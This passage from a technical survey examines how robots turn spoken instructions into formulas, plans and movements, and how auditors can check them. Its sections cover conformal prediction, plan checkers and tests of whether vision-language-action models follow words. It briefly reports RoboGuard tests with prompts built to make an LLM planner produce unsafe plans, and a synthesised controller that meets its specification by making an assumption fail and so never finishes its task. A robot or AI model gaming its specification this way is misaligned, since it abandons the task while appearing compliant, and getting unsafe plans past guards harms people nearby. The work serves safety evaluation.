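Repeating a translation on another computer may not reproduce the error. When Schön and colleagues ran their trained language models on a laptop and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the formulas matched for 84.2 to 98.8 per cent of instructions. Small differences in arithmetic can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. The classifier produced identical formulas on both machines.

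### Well-formed formulas that are wrong

A translator can write a formula that passes a grammar check but has the wrong meaning. If it writes ◇¬on(cup, stove) instead of □¬on(cup, stove), the formula only requires the cup to be off the stove at some moment, not always. A robot could satisfy that formula and still leave the cup on a hot burner.

Sometimes the formula leaves out part of the instruction. English and colleagues give the example of "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", translated as ◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room). A robot that visits both rooms without touching the box satisfies this formula. Schön and colleagues' translator can leave out the whole instruction. If its answers determine no part of a formula, it outputs "true", which every possible movement satisfies. They chose this only to guarantee valid syntax, but on a real robot it would be safer to treat an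 empty result as a refusal.

A formula can also match the speaker's words but miss the intention. If the cup is already on the stove when the person speaks, □¬on(cup, stove) is false from the start and no plan can satisfy it, even though the order makes sense. The "eventually" half is too weak, because the robot could satisfy it by touching the cup to the tray and then putting it on the floor. To require the cup to stay on the tray, the formula would need ◇□on(cup, tray), "eventually always on the tray".

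Schön and colleagues looked for such errors in their training data by translating twice and comparing the results. A language model reworded sentences whose formulas they knew, and a separate call to the same model translated the new wording back into a formula without seeing the original. The formulas were equivalent in 7,488 of 7,780 cases, and they discarded the rest. A robot could use a similar comparison to decide when to stop and ask. Agreement would be limited evidence that a translation is correct, since two calls to one model can make the same mistake.

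### When the formula is right but the cup is wrong

Checking the formula cannot reveal a grounding error, because the same software links "cup" to an object and evaluates whether on(cup, tray) is true. If it has linked "cup" to a measuring jug, the robot can put the jug on the tray and pass every check of the formula.

In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) separates whether a robot understood a request from whether its model of the world still matches reality. Quartey's LIMP system turns each instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects, which people can inspect. For the kitchen order, an inspector would want to see the image with the chosen cup marked, because the formula would look the same whichever cup the robot had chosen.

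A correct link can become wrong after the robot moves something. If the robot puts the cup on the tray and keeps its old map, the next instruction involving the cup will send the robot to the wrong place. Quartey's second system, REALM, predicts how a planned movement will change the scene and updates the affected part before the next instruction.

Grounding can also go wrong when a translator merges synonyms. The translator in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges names whose meanings are similar enough, so "vehicle" and "car" count as one answer. In the paper's worked example, "red package" becomes "red box". This is sensible if there is one red object, but in a storeroom with both a red box and a red package, it could hide the choice between them.

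### When a robot should ask

Some orders have several reasonable interpretations even when every word is clear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested instructions with vague names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") and vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). In the kitchen order, "not on the stove" may prohibit any contact with the stove, or only prohibit leaving the cup there.

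A clarifying question is useful if the possible interpretations of an instruction lead to different actions and the difference matters to the speaker. If someone asks for a soda and would accept either can on the table, a question only causes delay. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask or choose the plastic one. A language model's confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to ask, because it can be high for a wrong answer.

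KnowNo, the planner that Ren and colleagues built, has a language model write four possible next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards those below a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

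KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to bound the error rate on new ones. Developers collect example situations, called calibration cases, and have a person mark the correct option in each. Every case gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct option

A high score means the model assigned a low probability to the correct option. With N calibration cases and an accepted error level of ε, the developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error level of 5 per cent, they take the 95th smallest score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

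Suppose there are two cups on the counter, and the model scores "move the blue cup" at 0.52, "move the white cup" at 0.31 and every other option below 0.10. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which cup to move. If there were only one cup and the model scored moving it at 0.93, the robot would act without asking.

The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of falling within the first 95 places, in which case the correct option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer letters, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead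 of 67.

The 95 per cent is an average over both calibration sets and new cases, so a single calibration set can give a threshold that is too strict or too loose. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 calibration cases and adjusted the error level so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration case by its worst step, which makes one threshold valid for the whole sequence.

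A mobile robot using KnowNo in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent correct plans, chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials and completed the task in 76 per cent. Without help, the figures were 62 and 51 per cent. The robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee does not cover such failures. In a separate test, an arm sorted toy food in several steps with a target of 75 per cent. Over 50 trials, it chose correct plans in 76 per cent, but it asked for help at least once in 92 per cent.

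The guarantee also does not apply separately to trials in which the robot acts without asking. In the office kitchen, the robot acted without asking in about 33 per cent of trials, and 13 per cent of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from those trials, 39 per cent of unaided plans would be wrong. The real figure is probably lower, but to know it an auditor would need separate error counts for plans made with and without help.

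KnowNo mainly assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A threshold set with typed commands in tidy kitchens may fail when commands come through a noisy microphone or when there are twelve cups on the counter. KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the language model correctly lists the objects present, so a grounding error can make it fail. It assumes that the person answers correctly, too. The rule does not account for harm, so developers who want more caution around a microwave than around a fruit bowl have to set different error levels themselves.

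Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the method to temporal logic. Their translator builds a formula one symbol at a time. It queries a language model several times for each symbol and uses the share of identical answers as its confidence. If more than one symbol passes the threshold, the translator queries a second model in the same way and keeps only the symbols that pass with both models. If more than one symbol still remains, the user chooses between them, or stops the translation if none is right. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates of up to 99 per cent with user intervention as low as 0.378 per cent. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5 to 4 per cent.

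However, the user may have to choose between symbols such as ◇ and □, and people who can do that reliably have less need of a translator. For the kitchen order, a robot would do better to ask, "May the cup touch the stove on the way?"

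## Checking a plan against rules before the robot moves

Once a task is in a readable form, a program can compare it with a set of rules and refuse it before the arm moves. The simplest checkers examine one request at a time, while others check every step of a plan.

### Five checks on a wheelchair arm

VoiceGuard, the voice interface for Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm, has a checker of the simple kind. It examines the structured command from the language model, called a packet. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", the packet gives the cup as the target and a set position near the mouth as the destination. An ordinary rule-based program then runs five checks in order:

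1. The requested function and its fields match the permitted format.
2. The target and the destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained movement module exists for the task, and the task is authorised.
4. The arm's controller is ready, the target is visible, and no stop or pause is active.
5. The step size, speed and reach are within set limits.

If the packet passes all five checks, the arm carries out the task. If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user about it. For any other failure, the system rejects the packet and the arm stays still. The program logs every packet and its outcome.

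Each movement module is a small VLA trained on 50 demonstrations of one task, such as bringing the cup to the mouth. The program always gives the module the same instruction used in training, so the user's words never reach the network that moves the arm, and an auditor can list every instruction the arm might receive. But each new combination of object and destination needs another module and more demonstrations.

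The word "stop" bypasses these checks. The median delay from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint was 210 milliseconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 5 centimetres in that time, plus the distance it covered while the user was speaking. None of the 20 test stops failed, but with so few tests the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

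The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grips, which checking the packet could not have prevented. Lab members ran these tests on a fixed tray set-up, and there has not yet been a study with wheelchair users.

These five checks, like other checks on a tool call, cannot show whether the destination is the one the speaker meant. The language model writes a list of required checks into each packet, so an auditor should confirm that the program runs all five even if that list is incomplete.

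### How a program checks a whole plan

A plan can break a rule even if each of its steps would be acceptable in another order. Model checking tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula in everything the system can do. For a single plan, this means following one sequence of states.

The checker begins by turning the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states and arrows that tracks progress through the task. "Never" rules cause a difficulty here. Quartey points out that a run that has been safe so far cannot prove that something will never happen in an unlimited future. He limits such a ban to the time before the robot reaches its goal. For the kitchen order, that gives

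¬on(cup, stove) U (on(cup, tray) ∧ ¬on(cup, stove))

or "the cup stays off the stove until it is on the tray, and is off the stove then too". The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in Waiting. If the cup reaches the tray without having touched the stove, it moves to Done, which counts as acceptance. If the cup touches the stove first, it moves to Violated, and no arrow leads out of there.

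Next, the checker works out what each action in the plan would change. For this it needs an action model, which lists what must be true before an action and which facts the action adds or removes:

new state = (old state − removed facts) + added facts

Lifting the cup from the counter, for example, requires on(cup, counter) and an empty gripper. It removes both facts and adds holding(cup).

Suppose a plate is on the tray, so the robot has to make room for the cup. In plan A, the robot moves the plate first. In plan B, it picks up the cup first and then has to put it down somewhere to free the gripper.

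| Step | Plan A | Automaton | Plan B | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cup on the counter | Waiting | Cup on the counter | Waiting |
| 1 | Lift the plate off the tray | Waiting | Lift the cup | Waiting |
| 2 | Put the plate on the counter | Waiting | Put the cup on the stove | Violated |
| 3 | Lift the cup | Waiting | Lift the plate off the tray | Violated |
| 4 | Put the cup on the tray | Done | Put the plate on the counter | Violated |
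| 5 | | | Lift the cup off the stove | Violated |
| 6 | | | Put the cup on the tray | Violated |

The checker accepts Plan A and rejects Plan B, and it can report that step 2 was the problem. Both plans end with the cup on the tray and the plate on the counter, so a check of the final state alone would have accepted both.

The formula still doesn't restrict what happens after the cup reaches the tray, so a plan that then moved the cup to the stove would pass. An engineer can fix this by adding an arrow from Done to Violated and reading the verdict only after the last step.

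A controller that reacts to failed grips can produce many sequences, so the checker has to cover all of them. It pairs each controller state with each automaton state that can occur at the same time, and searches for a route to a forbidden pair. A controller with 37 states and an automaton with three give at most 111 pairs, which are easy to search, but ten more yes-or-no facts about the kitchen could multiply that number by 1,024.

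### Rules adapted to the scene

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is too general for an automaton. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn general rules into formulas for the robot's current surroundings. Engineers give the system, called RoboGuard, a list of the robot's functions and a few rules in plain English. The rules used in the tests were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

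While the robot is working, the language model receives the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the routes between them. The model goes through the rules step by step and writes a formula for each. If a person is in region 3, for instance, it might write □¬goto(region_3). RoboGuard joins the formulas with ∧, turns the result into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it.

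Ravichandran and colleagues describe this last stage as synthesising a plan that keeps as much of the original as safety allows. The simpler algorithm they print returns the whole plan if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns only the safety formula. It does not remove a bad step and keep the rest. This is less convenient for the user but easier to audit, because an approved plan is identical to the proposed one.

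RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent in tests with prompts designed to make the planner produce unsafe plans. The share was 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. Each check used one language model query and about 4,300 tokens.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the automaton stage never approves a plan that violates the safety formula. The remaining failures came from the formulas. In some scenes, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In an office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans that got through from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

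RoboGuard also depends on the map. If the map contains no people, there may be no formula to protect them until the robot finds someone and RoboGuard checks again. An approval based on an outdated map may therefore be outdated too, so an auditor needs to see the two together.

### Building the plan from the formula

Quartey's LIMP uses the automaton to construct a plan instead of checking a finished one. It looks for a path from the automaton's starting state to an accepting state, which becomes the outline of the plan. For each movement, it marks the areas the robot must reach and the areas it must avoid. A path planner then treats the areas to avoid as obstacles.

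Before the robot moves, a program translates the automaton into English statements for the user to inspect. If the user makes a correction, a language model rewrites the formula.

Quartey tested LIMP, without any such corrections, on 150 instructions in five real environments. He compared it with two systems in which a language model wrote a list of steps or a program. All three used the same language model, object-locating method and path planner. On the 76 instructions with complicated ordering or spatial constraints, LIMP produced a correct plan for about 72 per cent, compared with 37 and 38 per cent for the others. It did worse than the step-writing system on loosely worded requests (76 per cent compared with 96), such as when a person who likes fruit asked for "something I would like" to be put on the sofa.

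LIMP failed to produce a correct plan for more than a quarter of those 76 instructions. On the 39 that combined spatial descriptions with ordering, it put the subgoals in the right order in 92 per cent of cases, but only 79 per cent of the plans met every constraint. Because LIMP constructs its plans to satisfy their formulas, most of the errors probably arose before planning began, in translating the instructions into formulas or in choosing objects.

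The formula can also leave out details that matter. LIMP describes tasks with three basic predicates: near, pick and release. A ban on putting the cup on the stove might have to become a ban on going near the stove, which could stop the robot from reaching a tray beside it. Either a separate setting or the language model determines what distance counts as "near", so an auditor needs that distance as well as the formula.

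### Plan review by a language model

Rules cannot list everything that could be wrong with a plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a plan for making tea that pours twice and never adds tea. In the paper's system, a language model reviews each action, with up to five actions on either side for context. The model can keep the action, move it, remove it or insert a missing step.

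Researchers compared plans for household tasks with reference plans. Review by a version of Claude reduced the average number of ordering errors from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions hardly changed (10.3 before, 10.2 after). When a much smaller model reviewed the plans, ordering errors fell only to 15.1 and missing actions rose to 11.2. The ordering score compares the plans position by position, so one extra step near the start can make every later step count as an error.

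VerifyLLM also translates the task into temporal logic, but the logic software only checks the formula's syntax and does not test the plan against it. Such a test would not have helped much in the tea example. The formula requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve, but in any order, so a plan that serves before heating the water would satisfy it. Leaving out the translation raised ordering errors only from 9.5 to 9.8.

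Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the language model's judgement, which gives an auditor evidence about a plan but no guarantee. The best setting reached an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. Because the reviewer edits the plan, the trace should contain the versions from before and after the review so that an auditor can tell whether the planner or the reviewer introduced a mistake.

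### Controllers that satisfy the specification and never finish

Software can also synthesise a whole controller from a specification, including what the robot should do when an action fails. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a controller can meet its specification and still abandon the task.

A specification is realisable if some controller can keep its guarantees whatever the environment does, provided that the environment meets certain assumptions. Engineers need assumptions because no controller can deliver a cup if every grip fails forever. The specification has the form

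assumptions ⇒ guarantees

An implication is also true when its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy this one by making an assumption fail.

This happened with a simulated robot that had to take butter and bread to a dining table. The engineers had assumed that an unfinished move would eventually succeed. One synthesised controller contained a three-state loop in which the robot kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move again. Because the robot never started another move, the move could not succeed. That made the assumption false, so the controller no longer had to deliver anything. In the same way, a kitchen arm could fail to grip the cup once and then open and close its gripper over the tray indefinitely.

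Conner and colleagues therefore audit the finished controller as well as the specification. Their program treats the controller as a graph and follows its arrows. It checks for states with no way forward, actions not followed by exactly one reported outcome, and loops from which the goal is unreachable, like the one in the delivery task. If it confirms a defect, the software does not build the controller.

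Sometimes the audit cannot finish, and the result is "incomplete". Engineers can still build the controller for inspection or testing, but it keeps that label. This is right because the unexplored part of the search may or may not contain a defect, so an auditor should read "incomplete" as unknown.

Even a completed audit that finds no defects does not prove that the robot will finish its task. A controller may repeat a loop forever, even if the loop has an exit, when nothing forces it to leave. In six comparisons across four kinds of task, only one way of writing the retry rules produced working controllers every time. Those controllers are guaranteed to bring the robot to its goal only if, from some point on, its actions stop failing.

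### What the proof depends on

Quartey notes that a correct-by-construction plan is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its action model. The same applies to a plan that a model checker has accepted. An error in any of the three can make a valid proof useless.

Suppose the speech recogniser loses "not" and outputs "Put the cup on the tray, on the stove". The translator might reasonably conclude that the cup should visit both places:

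◇on(cup, tray) ∧ ◇on(cup, stove)

This formula reverses the verdicts on the two plans. The checker now rejects Plan A, because the cup never reaches the stove, and accepts Plan B. It has applied the formula correctly, so an auditor who sees only the formula, the plan and the verdict will not find an error.

A grounding error can have a similar effect even when the formula is right. If the label "tray" is attached to the stove, Plan A passes the check and the robot puts the cup on the stove. Action models can also be wrong because they leave something out. Conner and colleagues' simpler model of the delivery task leaves out doors, so a controller built from it has no action for opening a closed fridge.

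Safety rules can be independent of the command. The language model that writes RoboGuard's formulas never receives the user's words, so a lost "not" cannot change the formulas. With a general rule against putting plastic on hot surfaces, RoboGuard could reject Plan B even though the task formula requires it, as long as the map records that the cup is plastic and the stove is hot. VoiceGuard would also reject Plan B, because it has no module for taking a cup to a stove.

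This is a good reply for errors that lead to generally dangerous actions. It does not help if the speaker banned the stove because they had just cleaned it, since no general rule covers that. A rule that kept every cup off the stove would catch the error, but it would also stop someone from warming milk in a metal cup.

RoboGuard's formulas are independent of the spoken command, but they rely on the same map as the planner. If that map labels the stove "tray", the safety check can repeat the planner's mistake. A heat sensor on the gripper would guard against that error better than another rule.

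## Models that go from instruction to motion in one network

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually produces no plan that a program could check. Some recent models also take speech directly, so there is no transcript either. Experiments have found that the instruction sometimes has little effect on the robot's movements.

### From image and instruction to movement

A VLA divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token (here, a row of numbers). It also turns the instruction into tokens of the same format, so a single network can combine the word "cup" with the patches that show a cup. Developers train the network on demonstrations, which pair images and an instruction with the movements that carried out the task. They adjust the network until its output resembles those movements. If the images alone are enough to predict the movement, this training doesn't require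 the network to use the words.

Some VLAs output movements as if they were text. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLAS*, describe each movement with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open. They divide the range of each number into 256 equal bins and give each bin a token, reusing the 256 tokens that the language model needs least. If the position along one axis could vary by 10 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres. The network picks the seven tokens in order, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

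p(movement) = p(a₁ | input) × p(a₂ | input, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | input, a₁, …, a₆)

Here a₁ to a₇ are the seven tokens, and the input is the images and the instruction.

Other VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, use a continuous generator, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several rounds until they form a chunk of movements. Because the starting numbers are random, the same images and instruction can produce different movements. To reproduce a movement, an auditor therefore needs the random seed, the number the software used to generate the starting numbers.

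By default, neither kind of VLA outputs a task formula, marks the object it has chosen as the cup, or lists the steps it will take. An auditor can see that the gripper will move 3 centimetres to the left, but not whether it is heading for the tray. A program can still reject movements that are too fast or out of bounds, but it cannot check in advance that the cup will stay off the stove.

### Models that take speech directly

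VLAS and the newer Speech-π0.5 have no separate speech recogniser. Their developers argue that a recogniser adds delay or complexity and passes its errors on to the VLA. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a transcript loses the sound of the voice, which a robot could use to work out whose cup "my cup" is.

VLAS uses Whisper's encoder to turn speech into 1,500 rows of numbers, then merges them in groups of five. A small network converts the result into tokens for LLaVA, a vision-language model. Zhao and colleagues first trained the system to transcribe speech, then to answer spoken and written questions about images, and finally to move a robot arm. In the last stage, they replaced half the written instructions with synthetic speech.

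VLAS was tested on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, with 1,000 sequences of five tasks. An ordinary VLA trained on the same robot data completed an average of 3.80 tasks per sequence when given the correct text and 3.13 when given Whisper's transcripts of synthetic speech. VLAS completed 3.70 with synthetic speech and 3.61 with recordings of ten people. The comparison gives VLAS an advantage because it had trained on spoken versions of the benchmark's instructions and Whisper had not. A recogniser adapted to the same commands might close much of the gap and still produce a transcript.

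VLAS can also identify a speaker by voice and look up that person's belongings and preferences in a database. On tasks that needed this information, it succeeded in 86.5 per cent of runs, compared with 16.0 per cent without the lookup. An ordinary VLA with typed instructions and the same lookup reached 82.0 per cent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the database. The system retrieves the information as text, so an auditor could use a log of the identified speaker and the retrieved text to work out why the robot picked up somebody else's cup.

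Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added speech input to π0.5 in *Late Breaking Results*. Their model, Speech-π0.5, also uses a Whisper encoder, but compresses the encoder's 1,500 rows into 32 tokens. They trained one set of additional weights for the speech tokens and another for text and movement, so that learning the task would interfere less with understanding speech.

On a powerful data-centre processor, Speech-π0.5 began to move after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for Whisper followed by π0.5, but it succeeded less often. Nan and colleagues ran 500 trials per condition on each of two parts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Speech-π0.5 succeeded in 89.2 and 86.0 per cent of trials with voices from its training, and in 85.4 and 84.8 per cent with unfamiliar accents. The version with a recogniser succeeded in 95.6 and 95.0 per cent. Nan and colleagues label it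 "text oracle", which suggests that π0.5 may have received the correct text and that the scores may not include transcription errors. All the voices were synthetic.

Saving 215 milliseconds seems a poor reason to give up the transcript of a kitchen order. The saving occurs only once per command, because the robot can reuse a transcript for the whole task, and it is far less than the several seconds needed to read the order back.

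*End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a third model, ELLSA, which retains some readable output. It is designed to answer questions while it moves the arm. When someone interrupts with a command such as "Pause here", it should output "Action Cancelled" and stop, and did so in 94.3 per cent of tests. The text is a useful log entry, but that rate is too low for an emergency stop. ELLSA also processes speech in one-second blocks, which could add up to a second of delay. A stop function that bypasses the model, like VoiceGuard's, avoids that delay.

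### A transcript made only for the log

If the cup ends up on the stove and there is no transcript, an auditor can hear what the speaker said in the recording but can't tell from it whether the model registered the word "not". The auditor has no alternative transcripts or confidence scores to examine, and the robot had no text to read back before it moved.

A developer could run an ordinary speech recogniser alongside the model to log a transcript of each command. This would make the commands searchable without delaying the arm. But the transcript and the movement would come from different computations, so one could be right when the other is wrong. With Speech-π0.5, for example, a Whisper decoder could use all 1,500 rows of encoded sound to transcribe "not", while the model could lose the word when it compresses those rows into 32 tokens.

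The transcript could also contain errors that the model did not make. In the CALVIN tests, VLAS completed more tasks than the VLA that relied on Whisper's text, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to recognition errors. If they had logged Whisper's transcripts while running VLAS, an auditor might have blamed one of the robot's movements on a transcription error that had no effect on it.

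Taking the transcript from the same network that moves the arm is probably better, but it does not guarantee that the transcript matches the movement. Before it was trained on robot movements, the model behind VLAS had a word error rate of 2.79 per cent on English read aloud, about the same as Whisper. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether it could still transcribe after that training. Even if it could, the movement might not depend on every word in the transcript.

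VLAS also accepts typed instructions, so an auditor could run it twice on the same images, once with the recording and once with the logged transcript. If the movements differ, the transcript is not a full substitute for the speech. Matching movements could mean that the transcript is accurate or that neither instruction affected the movements.

### Whether the words affect the movement

Researchers have tested whether VLAs use their instructions by keeping the scene fixed and changing the words. A blank or meaningless instruction leaves the model with only the images to guide it. An instruction that names a different object or destination tests whether words can redirect the model.

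In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm moved almost exactly as before. They give this as an example and do not report how often it happened. They also note that the LIBERO benchmark's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in the objects' positions, so a model can score well by repeating familiar movements.

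Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave several models blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still performed about as well on LIBERO's object tasks, but much worse on the benchmark's long tasks. When they changed the target object in both the instruction and the success criterion, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the models' success rates fell nearly to zero.

Blank instructions have a larger effect on some other models. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that blank instructions reduced success on LIBERO from 94 to 25 per cent for π0 and from 95 to 50 per cent for π0.5. Both models clearly depend on the words, but π0.5 still completed half of its tasks without any.

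In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested which parts of an instruction π0.5 followed. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, checked that each was physically possible, and ran every new and original task 20 times.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original task | 750 of 800 |
| Object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 223 of 760 |
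| Destination | Place it on the stove instead of the plate | 0 of 260 |
| Description of position | The bowl to the right of the plate instead of the ramekin | 11 of 100 |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 19 of 60 |

The most worrying result for a kitchen order is that changing the destination in the instruction never led to a successful run, even when the object and the action stayed the same.

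A model that fails a new task may have followed the words but been unable to perform the movement. To check this, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Guide, Act*, compared a new instruction with a blank one in the same scene, with 50 runs of each. OpenVLA-OFT lifted the object from its original training task in 90 per cent of the blank runs and in 94 per cent of the runs that named a different object, and it never lifted the newly named object. In 96 per cent of paired runs, it lifted the same object first under both instructions. π0.5 did so in 90 per cent of pairs on longer tasks, and π0 in 86 per cent on a two-armed robot.

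Zheng and colleagues also had a controller move the gripper above the correct object before π0.5 took over. Over 390 runs with changed targets, this raised π0.5's rate of lifting the correct object from 40.0 to 91.5 per cent. π0.5 could evidently grip most of the objects but, without this help, often went to the wrong one.

A spoken instruction can tell a robot what to do ("put the cup on the tray") and may also restrict how it gets there ("not on the stove"). Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested five models on "how-level" instructions, which concern how to carry out a task, in another simulator. They collected failed runs and had a language model write a correction for each one. They repeated each run with the correction, a reversed version of it (for example, "right" instead of "left"), or only a new random seed.

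| Models | Failed runs | Success with new seed (%) | Success with correction (%) | Success with reversed correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The correction was not significantly better than its opposite for any of the five models. The new-seed results are harder to compare, because both kinds of correction kept the seed that had already led to failure. Park and colleagues also found that the arm moved further in the requested direction under the correction than under the reversed one in about 53 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

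In another test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the model could learn which side was open only from the instruction. Every successful run passed over the barrier. The task resembles keeping a cup away from a stove, except that the barrier was invisible to the camera and a stove would be visible.

Most of these results come from models trained on a narrow set of simulated scenes, so they may exaggerate the problem for robots with more varied training. The CALVIN results also show that the words of an instruction can matter a good deal, since the same VLA completed fewer tasks with Whisper's transcripts than with the correct text.

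### Why paraphrases can still cause failures

Rewording an instruction can make these models fail, which suggests that they do not ignore words. When Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite LIBERO's instructions, success fell from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent for OpenVLA and from 94.2 to 61.0 per cent for π0. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell less, from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent.

How an instruction is reworded also affects the success rate. Zheng and colleagues found that π0.5 still succeeded in 92 per cent of runs with paraphrased instructions. Zhan and colleagues used much more roundabout wording, such as calling a wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". With such descriptions, π0.5 succeeded in 30.4 per cent of runs and π0 in 7.4 per cent, compared with 95.0 and 91.4 per cent for simple word substitutions.

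Park and colleagues suggest that a model may use the instruction mainly as a label for a task it has already learned, which would make these findings compatible. If a robot has trained in a kitchen where the only task was to put the cup on the tray, the scene is enough to identify the task, so the robot performs it whether the instruction is correct, blank or about the stove. If it has learned in a second kitchen to put the cup on the tray, open a drawer and switch on the stove, it needs the instruction to choose between them. But it may recognise only the wording from its training, so an unfamiliar paraphrase could leave it unable to tell which task is meant.

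The training data make this more likely. Hou and Zhao note that LIBERO usually has only one task per layout, and cite an audit in which fewer than 2 per cent of instructions in VLA datasets were linguistically unique. Park and colleagues add that a typical demonstration has one instruction for its whole length, so the model has few examples linking particular words to particular movements. They also cite LIBERO-Para, a test in which paraphrasing the instructions substantially reduced success in a part of LIBERO where several tasks share a scene.

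Sensitivity to wording therefore does not prove that a robot understands its instructions. A robot that fails when someone says "mug" instead of "cup" is responding to the words, but it may only recognize familiar ones without understanding what they mean.

### Attempts to make models follow the words

More varied training helps only to a limited extent. Hou and Zhao retrained π0.5 on one new task and raised its success on that task from 3.75 to 90 per cent. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0 to 28 per cent. Adding LIBERO's other original tasks to the training cut success on the new tasks to 4 per cent. Training on 16 new tasks alone reduced success on them from 26.2 to 6.2 per cent, because the model lost some familiar patterns that had helped it before.

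Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success rate with reworded instructions rose from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that the model follows instructions, because a model that ignored them entirely would also be unaffected by rewording.

Zhan and colleagues tried to strengthen the influence of the instruction directly. Their method runs the model with and without the instruction and increases the difference:

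steered score = blank score + γ × (score with instruction − blank score)

Each score rates a possible movement, and γ is greater than 1. Suppose reaching for the nearest cup scores 5 with a blank instruction and 5.5 with the real one, while reaching for the correct cup scores 3 and 5. The robot would normally reach for the nearest cup. With γ = 2, the nearest cup scores 6 and the correct cup scores 7, so the robot reaches for the correct one.

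Together with training on varied wording, this steering raised π0.5's average success from 75.9 to 87.0 per cent across nine conditions, most of them with damaged or missing words. But one condition was a blank instruction, where success rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The steering cannot have used words there, because the two scores it uses are the same when the instruction is blank. The retrained model had presumably become better at guessing the task from the scene. In a kitchen, a robot that receives no instruction should stay still, though this would score zero on the test.

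Park and colleagues added a description of the current movement to each segment of the training demonstrations. After retraining, the five models moved in the direction given in a correction in about 84 per cent of cases, up from 53. They did not consistently complete more tasks, and their successful runs still passed over the transparent barrier.

Zheng and colleagues moved the choice of object out of the VLA. GPT-6 Astra marks the object and its destination in the camera images, an ordinary controller moves the arm near them, and a retrained π0.5 does the gripping and placing. The system uses this help only where earlier trials showed a benefit. Success with changed targets rose from 25 to about 52 per cent, which is still far from reliable. The marked points restore part of the missing record, because an auditor can see whether the system chose the tray or the stove before π0.5 is used.

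### What a logged instruction can show

Suppose a log contains the instruction "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove", and the cup ends up on the tray. The log is consistent with a robot that followed the instruction and with one that always puts cups on that tray. If the cup ends up on the stove even though the instruction was logged correctly, the model may have misunderstood "not", or it may have repeated a movement from training. In the second case, a better microphone or clearer wording would not help.

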